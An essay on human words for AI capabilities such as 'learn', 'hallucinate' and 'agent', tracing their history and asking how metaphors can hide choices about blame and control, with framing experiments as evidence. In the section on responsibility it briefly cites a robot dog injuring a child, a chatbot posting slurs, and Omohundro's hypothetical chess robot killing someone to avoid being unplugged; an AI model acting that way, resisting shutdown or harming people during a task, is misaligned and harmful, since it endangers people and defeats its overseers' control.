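# Human Words for AI Capabilities and the Political Choices They Can Hide

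## What are human terms for AI, and where did they come from?

People commonly describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in words that first applied to human beings. Journalists and AI companies say that these systems learn, reason, hallucinate and decide, and the companies sell them as assistants or coworkers. Some computer scientists have objected to this vocabulary since the 1970s, and more recently linguists and philosophers have too. Critics say the words exaggerate what the machines can do. They also make a political objection, that familiar words can lead people to accept an answer about who should pay for an AI system's raw material, who is to blame when it causes harm and who should be in charge of it, without noticing that there was a choice to make. Others reply that the human words are often accurate, and that dismissive words such as "autocomplete" also serve some people's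 interests.

An invented but ordinary news sentence gives an idea of how dense the vocabulary can be. The human terms are in italics:

> The law firm's new AI *assistant* is a *neural* network that *learned* from millions of documents. It *decided* to cite a court ruling it had *hallucinated*, then *told* a partner that it had *checked* the source.

That makes seven human terms, and the abbreviation "AI" contains an eighth, "intelligence". A reporter could tell the same story with fewer of them. A law firm bought a program that produces text. A lawyer typed a question, and the program returned an answer with a reference to a ruling that does not exist. A partner typed another question, and the program returned a sentence stating that the source was genuine. This version is longer and duller, but it includes the lawyer, whom the original leaves out.

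A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another. Metaphorical naming in AI means giving a machine's function a name from human mental or social life. A human term is a word for human thought, feeling, action or social role applied to an AI system, and a deflationary term is a word that presents the system as a mere mechanism or instrument, such as "tool" or "probabilistic automation". Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for what happens in the mind of the reader or user, and distinguishes it from anthropomorphization, in which a writer or designer puts human features into a description or a product. Either can occur without the other. A reader may take "the model thinks" as shorthand without believing that the model thinks, and many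 people grow fond of a robot vacuum cleaner whose manual describes it in purely mechanical terms.

Many human terms also have two meanings, a narrow technical one used by specialists and an everyday one. In everyday use, a hallucination is a vivid perception of something that is not there, while in the technical sense it is a false or fabricated output. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces the same split through a series of words. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, but in practice developers usually pursue it through narrower stand-ins, such as a statistical model of which answers people prefer. "Reasoning" can mean only that a model writes intermediate text before its final answer. The researchers who popularised that technique, under the name "chain of thought", left open whether the network was actually reasoning,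 but used the word without quotation marks in their title. A single word may therefore be a plain description in one sense and a metaphor in the other, and newspapers rarely make clear which sense they mean.

Whether a word fits depends on what the machine does. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is essentially a large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by running text through it and having it compute, at each point, the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After enough repetitions, the formula can produce fluent continuations of text that was not in the training data. Developers usually train it further, adjusting the numbers to favour answers that people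 prefer or that pass an automatic check. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. An AI agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, to complete a task. Other software runs the model's output as a command and returns the result as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

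Even this account leans on "train" and "choose".

### Four kinds of human term

Inie and colleagues, a group of computing researchers and linguists, reviewed earlier criticism of AI language and identified four kinds of human terms: properties of a cognizer, agency, biological metaphors and properties of a communicator. These terms describe the machine as a thinker, an actor, an organism or a speaker, respectively.

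| The machine as | Examples from Inie and colleagues | In the news sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | "know", "decide" | "learned", "decided", "hallucinated" |
| Actor | "collect", "choose" | "decided", "checked" |
| Organism | "neural nets", "synapses" | "neural" |
| Speaker | "ask", "tell" | "told" |

To decide which verbs counted as thinker words, the researchers used FrameNet, a linguistic database of the roles that words assign to other parts of a sentence. "Imagine", for instance, requires a cognizer, the one who imagines, so anyone who puts a computer in that role attributes cognition to it, intentionally or not. The researchers treated verbs of communication the same way. Actor words needed more care because machines can act without seeming human, as a pump does when it moves water. The researchers therefore included only words that imply some degree of intention or independence.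 Even so, "collect" seems borderline, since a rain gauge also collects water.

They acknowledge that the kinds overlap and do not expect the four to cover everything. A machine that "decides" is both thinker and actor, and one that "sees" is both organism and thinker. "Assistant" in the news sentence is a social role, which has no row of its own in the table. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to similar words, such as "friend", "tutor" and "co-write", which present a product as a companion or a collaborator. They also count words for mental failure among the thinker words. Saying that a program "ignores" an instruction suggests that it could have paid attention to it, and saying that it sometimes "hallucinates" suggests that it perceives the world correctly the rest of the time.

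Each kind of term raises a different question. For "know", the question is whether the machine can know things; for "neural", how closely it resembles a brain; and for "choose", who actually made the choice. For "told", it is whether anybody stands behind the statement. Bender and Inie answer that nobody does, because no one is accountable for the text the system puts out. These questions about meaning do not establish that the words change anyone's mind. Inie and colleagues surveyed 954 people and found that human wording produced no overall gain in trust.

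### Naming the field

Worry about the everyday meanings of words such as "think" is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reprints the opening of a 1950 paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. Turing considered defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use, but called that attitude "dangerous".

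The name "artificial intelligence" came five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, wrote it with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They proposed a two-month study by ten men, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Some of their wording was careful, such as "simulate" here and "hypothetical" before "neurons" elsewhere. But they already described machines in human terms. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts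 and improve themselves, and they planned to study the part that randomness might play in creative thinking.

McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" over several drier names. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) reprints accounts of his reasons by Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck, both historians of the field. McCarthy and Shannon had been editing a collection of papers together, and Shannon insisted on calling it *Automata Studies* because he found anything else too flashy. The collection attracted highly mathematical papers about automata, when McCarthy wanted work on language, games and intelligence, and he took this as a lesson about titles. A number of the participants at Dartmouth objected to his phrase. The alternatives were "cybernetics", "automata studies", "machine intelligence" and "complex information processing", which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon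 preferred.

Cybernetics was the most established of these rivals. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had developed it as the study of control and feedback, or how a system adjusts its behavior in response to its surroundings. McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, explained that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. The proposal's contents support this account, since neither control nor feedback is among its seven research topics.

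Accounts differ on how calculated the name "artificial intelligence" was. LaCroix and colleagues call it a provocative label that McCarthy intended to attract attention and funding, and they treat it as the beginning of a long habit of inflated naming. Artzi looked for something nefarious in the episode and found only conventional academic marketing and marking of territory. McCarthy's own account partly supports both readings, because he wanted a name that would draw in different people and keep Wiener's out. It does not show that he wanted the public to imagine machines with human minds. In 1988 he recalled that the group had looked at human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, but this recollection came three decades later and he had the largest stake in the name.

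The name "AI" also covers very different kinds of system. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that using one label for systems that predict how proteins fold, play chess and translate languages creates the illusion of one flexible learner, when the systems are separate and purpose-built. Her argument was stronger ten years ago, because a single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Part of what Bender calls an illusion has become an ordinary product. Her point still holds for the specialised programs that share the label, and a reader who sees "AI" in a headline cannot tell from the word which kind of system the story is about.

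### McDermott on self-deception, Dijkstra on blame

The first well-known attack on human terms came from an AI researcher, Drew McDermott, in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He criticised what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic here is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program to remember what it is for, and it does not affect how the program runs. According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, a wishful mnemonic describes what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does.

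McDermott's main example was a researcher who gives the name UNDERSTAND to a program's central loop, the block of instructions it repeats. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the passage at length. McDermott wrote that the researcher begs the question, because the name assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and that "He may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label is renamed G1073, the link records only that happiness is a G1073, because the apparent knowledge came from the reader's understanding of the English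 words.

McDermott held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so a program could earn the name UNDERSTAND if its performance still looked like understanding when the program was called G0034. Mitchell, a computer scientist, applied the argument to more recent systems. She noted that researchers had called one set of language tests the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and that when programs beat the human scores on tests of this kind, headlines announced that computers had outperformed people at understanding language. To the defence that experts use such words as shorthand and know better, she replied that the shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think, though she supported the claim about experts with quotations and no measurements. She also objected in 2021 that machines which had "learned" something often failed to use it in a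 new setting. Language models have since become much better at this, so the verdict on "learn" may change, but McDermott's 1976 test is still just as useful.

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that programmers call a bug an error. He wrote that this "squarely puts the blame where it belongs", with the programmer, whereas "bug" suggests a creature that crept in while the programmer was looking the other way. Dijkstra thought the change would also alter people's standards, because people see a program with one bug as almost correct, while a program with an error is simply wrong. "Bug" is not a human term, but any metaphor that blames something other than the responsible person hides that person's responsibility in the same way.

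Dijkstra also objected to human terms for programs, and he suggested fining people who used them: a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for professors. His concern was how programmers reason, not blame. A programmer who pictures a program as a person who wants and knows things will follow it step by step, when it is more efficient to prove something about all its possible runs at once. He illustrated the difference with a puzzle. If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? One could try every arrangement, but it is more efficient to notice that each domino covers one white and one black square, while the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work. Dijkstra also criticised more sober-sounding terms. He mocked "software maintenance", since programs do not wear out, and he thought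 "programming tools" rested on an equally shallow analogy, though few people now hear "tool" as a metaphor.

McDermott and Dijkstra worried about different failures, and fixing one does not fix the other. McDermott's researcher has a false belief about what the program does, which evidence can correct. Dijkstra's programmer may know exactly how the fault arose and still welcome the word "bug" because it shifts the blame. If an AI agent really does weigh several options and select one, "the agent decided" describes the machine fairly but leaves out the company that deployed the agent and set its limits. Conversely, a loop named UNDERSTAND in a program that nobody else ever sees may fool its author completely without shifting blame onto anyone. Recent critics tend to combine the two complaints. Bender and Inie object in one paragraph that human terms oversell AI systems and let developers escape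 responsibility for harmful output. They cite McDermott as the originator of the criticism, but the passage they quote from him supports only the charge of overselling.

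## How can a word carry a political proposal without stating it?

Nobody who calls a programming error a "bug" asserts that the programmer is blameless. Dijkstra thought the word had that effect anyway, and critics of human terms for AI need to explain how this could happen. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. A speaker takes a word for a familiar thing and applies it to something less familiar.
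2. Listeners carry over some of what they expect of the familiar thing.
3. Those expectations make one policy seem more natural than its rivals.
4. The policy gains support although nobody has given a reason for it, so its opponents have no argument to answer.

A hospital can describe software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays as an assistant or as a tool. Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue in a 2025 paper, summarised in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, that calling the software an "assistant", "ally" or "friend" attributes to it a moral agency it cannot have. Responsibility for a missed tumour, for example, can then shift away from the radiologist, whereas calling the software a "tool" keeps it there. The word "assistant" can therefore reduce radiologists' responsibility without the hospital having to announce the change.

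In this example the third step is weak. A senior doctor normally answers for an assistant's mistakes, so people who hear "assistant" could just as well conclude that nothing has changed. "Tool" is not neutral either, because it directs attention to the radiologist who used the software and away from the company that sold it. Only experiments can show which expectations people carry over.

### Blight and the natural community

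A fuller example comes from housing policy, in Schön's *Generative metaphor* (1993), an essay that Donald Schön of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first published in 1979. Schön thought the main difficulties in social policy lie more in "problem setting", or framing what is wrong, than in finding the best way to fix it. People often frame a problem by telling a story that rests on a metaphor. He called a metaphor generative when people apply a way of seeing from one area of life to another and come to see new problems and solutions there. According to UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of world problems, the hallmark of such a metaphor is a sense that it is obvious what is wrong and what needs fixing.

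Schön's example is the slum. "Blight" is a word for a plant disease, so calling a slum blighted suggests that it should be treated. The treatment may include surgery, which here means demolishing the diseased part of the city. Someone who sees the same streets as a natural community will want to protect it and improve life there, and will see demolition as harm rather than treatment.

By then, the medical vocabulary had already reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the owners of a department store in Southwest Washington challenged a plan to take over and redevelop their whole district, which officials called Area B. Nobody lived in the store, and it was not slum housing. The owners argued that clearing slums might justify taking property, but making a neighbourhood look better did not. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, rejected this argument. Experts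 had concluded, he wrote, that planners must treat the area as a whole to keep it from becoming a slum again, "as though possessed of a congenital disease". Removing only the offensive buildings would be a "palliative", which eases symptoms without curing the disease. This language suits the decision well, because a sound shop in a diseased area is still part of that area, and a doctor who removes only the visible sores has not cured the patient. The Act of Congress behind the plan did not define "blighted areas".

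The decision rested on more than the metaphor. Douglas's legal ground was that legislatures, not courts, decide what the public needs, and that holds whatever one calls the neighbourhood. Surveys of Area B also found that 64.3% of the dwellings were beyond repair and 57.8% had outside toilets. But more than a third of the dwellings were satisfactory or repairable, and the survey data could not settle whether it was right to take those too. Area B had 5,012 residents, 97.5% of them Black. Douglas recorded these figures and noted that at least a third of the new homes would have low rents. He did not discuss where the residents would live in the meantime or whether they wanted to stay together, the first questions for anyone who saw the neighbourhood as a community.

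The community picture can also mislead people. Someone who admires the ties between neighbours may pay too little attention to the 60.3% of dwellings without a bath, and "natural" suggests something that will thrive if the city leaves it alone. Schön thought people already use such metaphors without noticing, and that an unnoticed metaphor works on them like a "spell". He advised stating the metaphor openly and checking where the analogy holds and where it fails, rather than just choosing the kinder metaphor. For example, an infection spreads by contact, but the lack of a bath does not spread from one house to the next.

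Schön also held that facts cannot settle this kind of conflict, because each side has already chosen facts that suit its metaphor. That seems too strong, since anyone defending the community in Area B would still have had to deal with the finding that most of the houses were past repair.

### What a metaphor highlights and hides

Schön's account explains why a particular policy seems obvious, but it explains less fully why people attach expectations to a word. *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003), first published in 1980 by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, provides the explanation that many later studies of AI metaphors use. They argued that metaphor is a matter of thought and action as well as words. English speakers talk about arguments as if they were wars, with positions to attack and claims to defend, and they also treat the other person as an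 opponent and try to win. Lakoff and Johnson asked readers to imagine a culture in which people thought of an argument as a dance and tried to perform it gracefully, which outsiders would probably not recognise as arguing.

A metaphor raises several expectations at once because people already connect the familiar thing with other ideas. People talk about spending, wasting, budgeting and investing time, as they do money. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable commodities, so anyone who thinks of time as money will also tend to think of it as limited and valuable. Lakoff and Johnson called these consequences entailments. A speaker who introduces a metaphor does not have to list its entailments, because listeners can work them out, usually without noticing.

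Lakoff and Johnson held that a metaphor which helps people grasp one side of a thing necessarily hides other sides of it. People who think of an argument as a battle can lose sight of the fact that the two parties may be helping each other to find a mistake. Their political example was the metaphor that labour is a resource. In a passage reproduced by hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English, they discussed countries that boast of an almost inexhaustible supply of "cheap labor". Cheap coal or timber benefits the buyer, but cheap labour also means that somebody earns a low wage. They wrote that the phrase sounds neutral but "hides the reality of human degradation". They added that capitalist and socialist countries alike used the metaphor in their economic policies, so an assumption that a word hides need not belong to one political side.

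This evidence is limited because Lakoff and Johnson relied mainly on linguistic examples, and people do not always believe what their idioms suggest. Someone who says that the sun rises knows that the earth turns. A person who can stop and reflect on a metaphor is also not completely bound by it, according to hellog, whose writer admits to living inside the labour metaphor.

### Sentences without people

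Grammar can also leave people out of an account. When the machine is the subject of a sentence, the sentence can be complete without mentioning any people. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, called the result sociotechnical blindness, which they defined as "blindness to all of the human actors involved" and to all the decisions that go into making an AI system. Their definition of an AI system included the machine, the people who launch, monitor and maintain it, and the institutions in which it operates.

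One of their examples is a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on fixed criteria. When two companies tie, the designers can have the program ask its user what to do, or have it pick the first company alphabetically, the oldest, or one at random. If they chose the alphabetical rule, "The agent chose Acme" is a fair report of what happened, but it omits the designers, who decided how to break the tie long before it occurred.

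A sentence can leave out the people responsible without using any human term, as "The bridge collapsed" leaves out the engineers. But readers can still ask who was responsible, since a bridge can't be. "The agent chose" names a chooser, so readers who wonder who made the choice seem to have the answer and may not ask further. This is one reason human terms could hide people more thoroughly than other words do, though it is an argument about grammar and not a finding about readers.

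Johnson and Verdicchio applied the idea to a case the philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined in 2004, in which AIBO, a robot dog, learns that its battery lasts longer if it gallops. It gallops around the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias thought that nobody could have foreseen this or could justly be held responsible for it, and he called such a situation a responsibility gap. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that the designers, who had given the dog the aim of saving power and the ability to gallop, should also have given it the aim of avoiding obstacles. In their view, the gap appears only because Matthias's story leaves the designers out. They thought much the same about the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racial slurs it had picked up from Twitter users, arguing that better testing or closer observation might have prevented it.

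Their reply works well for the dog but is less convincing as a general rule, because they also held that a machine stays within limits its designers set, even when it learns. When the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess robot that kills a person to avoid being unplugged, they answered that somebody would first have to equip the robot with the means to kill. But an AI agent that writes and runs its own code can do far more than its designers had in mind, so knowing its limits doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. Still, somebody connected it to other computers and gave it permission to use them. Saying "the agent did it" leaves that person out, whether or not the person could have foreseen the result.

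### The word "agent"

Johnson and Verdicchio also blamed some of the public's fear of AI on the word "autonomous". Engineers call a machine autonomous when it selects its course of action while running, without human approval. Other people tend to hear the human sense, which involves free will and interests of one's own. Johnson and Verdicchio treated this as a misunderstanding and worried that it would hold back AI research. LaCroix and colleagues are more suspicious, because such a misunderstanding can benefit the person who causes it.

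They start from polysemy, the ordinary case of a word having several related meanings, and regard most of it as innocent. Strategic polysemy is using such a word to benefit from its broad meaning while keeping the narrow one available as a defence. They compare it with insinuation. George W. Bush used to cite *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans, as an example of a mistake by the Supreme Court. Opponents of abortion could take this as a sign that he was willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, though he had said nothing that committed him to it. LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a similar practice with technical terms. A speaker uses a word that has a specialised definition, the audience takes it in the familiar sense, and the speaker can fall back on the definition if anyone objects. Objecting is also harder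 than going along, they point out, because "language models hallucinate" passes without comment, while anyone who denies it must first explain what they mean.

"Agent" has at least three meanings that matter here:

- In everyday and philosophical use, an agent is a being that pursues goals, deliberates, forms intentions and sometimes bears moral responsibility.
- In computer science, it can be any program that turns inputs into actions, perhaps repeatedly and perhaps with a reward signal. A thermostat comes close to qualifying.
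- In business and law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, as a travel agent does for a customer. Economists call the other party the principal, and they study what happens when the agent's interests differ from the principal's.

Google's description of AI agents, which LaCroix and colleagues quote, draws on all three. It calls them software systems that complete tasks on behalf of users and have "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". Soon after Google promoted its agents at its 2025 developer conference, *Wired* asked "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" LaCroix and colleagues describe how a developer could then retreat to the claim that an "agentic" system is only a loop that runs a language model's output as commands. They see the language model as the new part of this loop, which otherwise uses old ideas.

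LaCroix and colleagues think the deniability matters because people usually hold agents morally responsible. If the software is an agent in the everyday sense, some of the blame for its mistakes seems to belong to it. But retreating to the technical sense would not help a company that wants to avoid blame. A loop cannot be at fault, so insisting that the product is only a loop draws attention to whoever built it or switched it on. The company would need the everyday sense when the product causes harm and the technical sense when a customer complains that it is less clever than promised. A company could do this, but LaCroix and colleagues give no case of one doing it with "agent". The Google description and the headlines are evidence that people use the broad sense, but LaCroix and colleagues only infer that a company would retreat from it if pressed.

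The history of the word "agent" doesn't fully support the charge either. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the word has long had a legitimate technical use in robotics, decision theory and reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. They object to how its meaning drifts as it moves from research papers to advertisements.

The word "strategic" has a similar problem. LaCroix and colleagues define strategic polysemy in one place as something a speaker intends. Elsewhere they write that it requires no conscious intention to deceive, only foreseeable effects and institutions that reward them. Most readers will take "strategic" to mean that somebody has a plan, so the critics' own term has a strong everyday sense and a weaker technical one. They explain the weaker sense openly, although they also argue that caveats and footnotes do not excuse a misleading term. The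 weaker sense is easier to defend because it requires no evidence about what anyone at Google was thinking.

There is still little research on the word "agent." Making Science Public surveyed dozens of studies of AI metaphors, mostly from 2025, and found no detailed analysis of "agent" as a metaphor.

### Metaphors at five stages of policy

A metaphor can become established long before anyone drafts a law. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, and he distinguished five stages at which an analogy can influence how a society deals with a technology. He gives examples for each:

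1. **Innovation.** In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns denounced cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and official philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine. The dominant view in Soviet science came to be that computers were "tools to think with" and not thinking machines. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.
2. **Study of the effects.** The analogy between software code and legal texts encouraged legal scholars to examine what code means and does in society, as well as how it works.
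3. **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasised the injuries these weapons cause, and this helped their campaigns for a ban. The same emphasis has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
4. **Policymaking.** Officials who describe AI systems as products tend to turn to product safety rules. Those rules can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like injuries to a consumer.
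5. **Legislation and the courts.** In the mid-2000s, American judges in censorship cases about search engines tended to compare them with newspaper editorials. Editors are largely free to print what they like, so the comparison suited the search companies.

"Tool" and "product" are deflationary terms, but in these examples they steer people just as a human term might. The Soviet case is the most striking, because there the plain mechanical word was the politically approved one. It is also hard to tell cause from effect in that case, since Soviet officials had political reasons to distrust a fashionable American science, and the vocabulary may have followed from the distrust. Much of the evidence at the five stages is historical interpretation of this sort. Maas is cautious about it and does not think that metaphors decide policy by themselves. He regards an analogy as more or less suitable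 for some purpose, not as right or wrong.

Courts may also make it harder to fall back on a narrow definition. In many jurisdictions, judges interpret the words of a statute by their ordinary meaning, and Maas warns that they could do the same with expert terms such as "frontier AI". If a law mentioned AI "agents" without defining them, judges might likewise give little weight to the engineers' definition.

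### When does a word hide a choice?

If the four steps applied to every borrowed word, they would imply political proposals where there are none. Computer engineers have said "memory" since the 1940s, and it is hard to think of anyone the word has harmed. If they had all said "storage" instead, computers would have cost the same and the law would have treated them the same way. People don't expect a memory chip to forget or reminisce as a person does, because long use has taught them what the word means for computers. LaCroix and colleagues seem to accept the word too. In a table of plainer substitutes for inflated terms, they replace "agent" with a model in a "control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy".

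LaCroix and colleagues also accept that metaphors can be productive. Early twentieth-century psychologists studied how animals learn from rewards, and computer scientists borrowed the idea for learning algorithms. Neuroscientists later used those algorithms to explain how certain brain cells signal that a reward was better or worse than expected. LaCroix and colleagues think problems start when such words reach people without the specialists' background knowledge, and they write that human terms for AI circulated largely among experts until the 1990s. One of their own footnotes counts against that date, since it quotes a 1958 *New York Times* story about a Navy computer that would one day "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

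So a borrowed word is not enough. A hidden political choice is a decision that affected people could reasonably dispute, but that the wording presents as already settled or as no decision at all. For a word to hide one, three things must hold:

- **There is a real alternative.** Some other decision is possible, and some of the people affected would have reason to prefer it.
- **The word favours one option.** People who hear it lean towards that option more than they would after an equally accurate description in other words.
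- **The audience does not notice.** The people who hear it do not realise that it favours anything.

Rival metaphors are a good sign that an alternative exists. Maas gives the example of data. Calling data "oil" implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it and that its earlier history does not matter. "Sunlight" suggests that everybody should share it, "public utility" that governments should invest in maintaining it, and "labour" that it belongs to the people whose activity produced it. To check the second condition, one can use McDermott's renaming test, replacing "the blighted area" with "Area B" and seeing whether clearing all of it still looks like the obvious course. The resulting impression is only a start, since the person making the substitution already suspects the word. The third condition depends on the audience, which has to be specified. The store owners in Washington knew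 that calling their district blighted put their property at risk, and they went to the Supreme Court over it, but a newspaper reader who had never seen Area B might have noticed nothing.

The word "memory" fails the first condition when it refers to a chip, because nobody was choosing between policies. That can change when the word is used for something else. Some chatbots now have a feature called memory, which saves details from a user's earlier conversations. "It remembers you" and "the company keeps a file on you" can both accurately describe this feature, but the second makes people more likely to ask how long the company keeps the file and who can read it. "Killer robot" meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because everyone can tell that it favours a ban.

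"Agent" easily meets the first condition, because people can reasonably disagree about who should pay for an agent's mistakes and what it may buy, sign or delete without asking a human. The second condition is harder to establish, because the word has several senses that suggest different answers about who is to blame. The everyday sense suggests the software itself, the business sense the person it acts for, and the technical sense whoever built the loop. The word's effect therefore depends on which sense people have in mind, and that may differ between a customer, a judge and an engineer. As for the third condition, anyone who writes a magazine headline about who is to blame when agents go wrong has at least noticed the question.

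## Does the wording change what people judge and do?

Psychologists can test whether a word makes people lean towards one option. They write two versions of a text that give the same facts in different words, randomly assign readers to a version, and compare what the readers then think or do. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference, which psychologists call a framing effect. Without random assignment, the cause would be unclear. If people who call a chatbot a friend trust it more than people who call it a program, they may have chosen the word because they already trusted it.

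### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of metaphor and policy, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), gave 485 students in California a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. Both versions contained the same figures, including a rise from 330 murders in 2004 to over 500 in 2007. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

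The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone wanted to catch the beast and then cage or kill it. For the virus, they wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If people carry over what they expect of the familiar thing, as Lakoff and Johnson argued, the beast should make them think of police and prisons, and the virus of causes and prevention. The students' answers fitted this prediction. Of those who read about the beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about the virus. The others mainly proposed social reform, such as reducing poverty or improving schools.

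Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran more experiments with adults recruited online and found that changing one word was enough to produce the effect. When the report opened with "Crime is a beast", 71% proposed enforcement, compared with 54% when "beast" was replaced by "virus". The words had no such effect outside the metaphor. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, 64% and 65% proposed enforcement.

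The metaphor's position mattered too. In another pair of experiments, participants chose which part of Addison's crime problem to investigate further. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose police or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31% and 36%, not a reliable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand the information that follows. If that holds for AI, a word in a headline or a product's name should matter more than the same word in the last paragraph.

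When the researchers asked the students to underline the most influential part of the report, only 3% chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, their later series of experiments, found the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. This supports the idea that a word can influence people without their noticing, but underlining is a weak test. A student could have noticed the metaphor and still underlined the crime figures, because statistics are a more respectable reason than a figure of speech.

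In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect. Because the original experiments had no neutral version to compare with the metaphors, they added one that began "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without later phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could fit either a beast or a virus and so extend the metaphor. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and the metaphor made no significant difference in any experiment. In the largest, an enforcement policy was the first choice of 53% of people who had read "beast", 55% who had read "virus" and 56% who had read "problem". In the two experiments that also recorded people's preferences beforehand, reading about crime moved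 people towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

The disagreement was partly about how to classify one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier work and counted it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked people to rate each policy from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). The average rating for this policy had fallen from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014, perhaps because of news about race and policing in those years. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they also found the framing effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

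Rescoring the answers after a negative result gives researchers a lot of freedom, so this is not very convincing by itself. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment, which is better evidence because it avoids this problem. They gave 521 people only two policies to choose from, street patrols or changes to education, and again found the effect. But they reported effects of .17 and .15 in their earlier experiments with five policies, on a scale where researchers usually regard .1 as small and .3 as medium. It seems that a metaphor can shift some people's policy preferences a little, but that changing the list of policies or the scoring can make the shift disappear.

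Steen and colleagues also suggested that a metaphor may influence people only when they need it to understand the subject. Most people already know what crime is, but few know how a language model works. Framing could therefore affect people's views of AI more than their views of crime, though the crime experiments cannot show whether it does.

### Who is responsible for a computer's portrait?

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. Christie's announced that it was "not the product of a human mind", but several people had contributed to it. Obvious, a Paris art collective, selected, printed and sold the image, and kept all the money. Researchers had invented the type of algorithm that generated it, and Obvious seems to have reused code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had put online.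 The algorithm had learned from Renaissance paintings.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based two studies on this case. Participants read about a similar picture and rated how responsible each party was for it. There were five parties:

- the AI system
- the artist, who trained the algorithm
- the technologist, who created the learning algorithm
- the curator, who chose the picture and took it to auction
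- the crowd, whose work supplied the training images.

In the first study, the researchers measured how humanlike each participant thought the AI was and compared the half who saw it as more humanlike with the rest. The first group gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the second. The first group also gave the technologist and the crowd higher ratings, and the artist about the same one, so people can blame a machine more without blaming humans less. Because the researchers did not vary how they described the AI, the study shows only a correlation, not the effect of wording.

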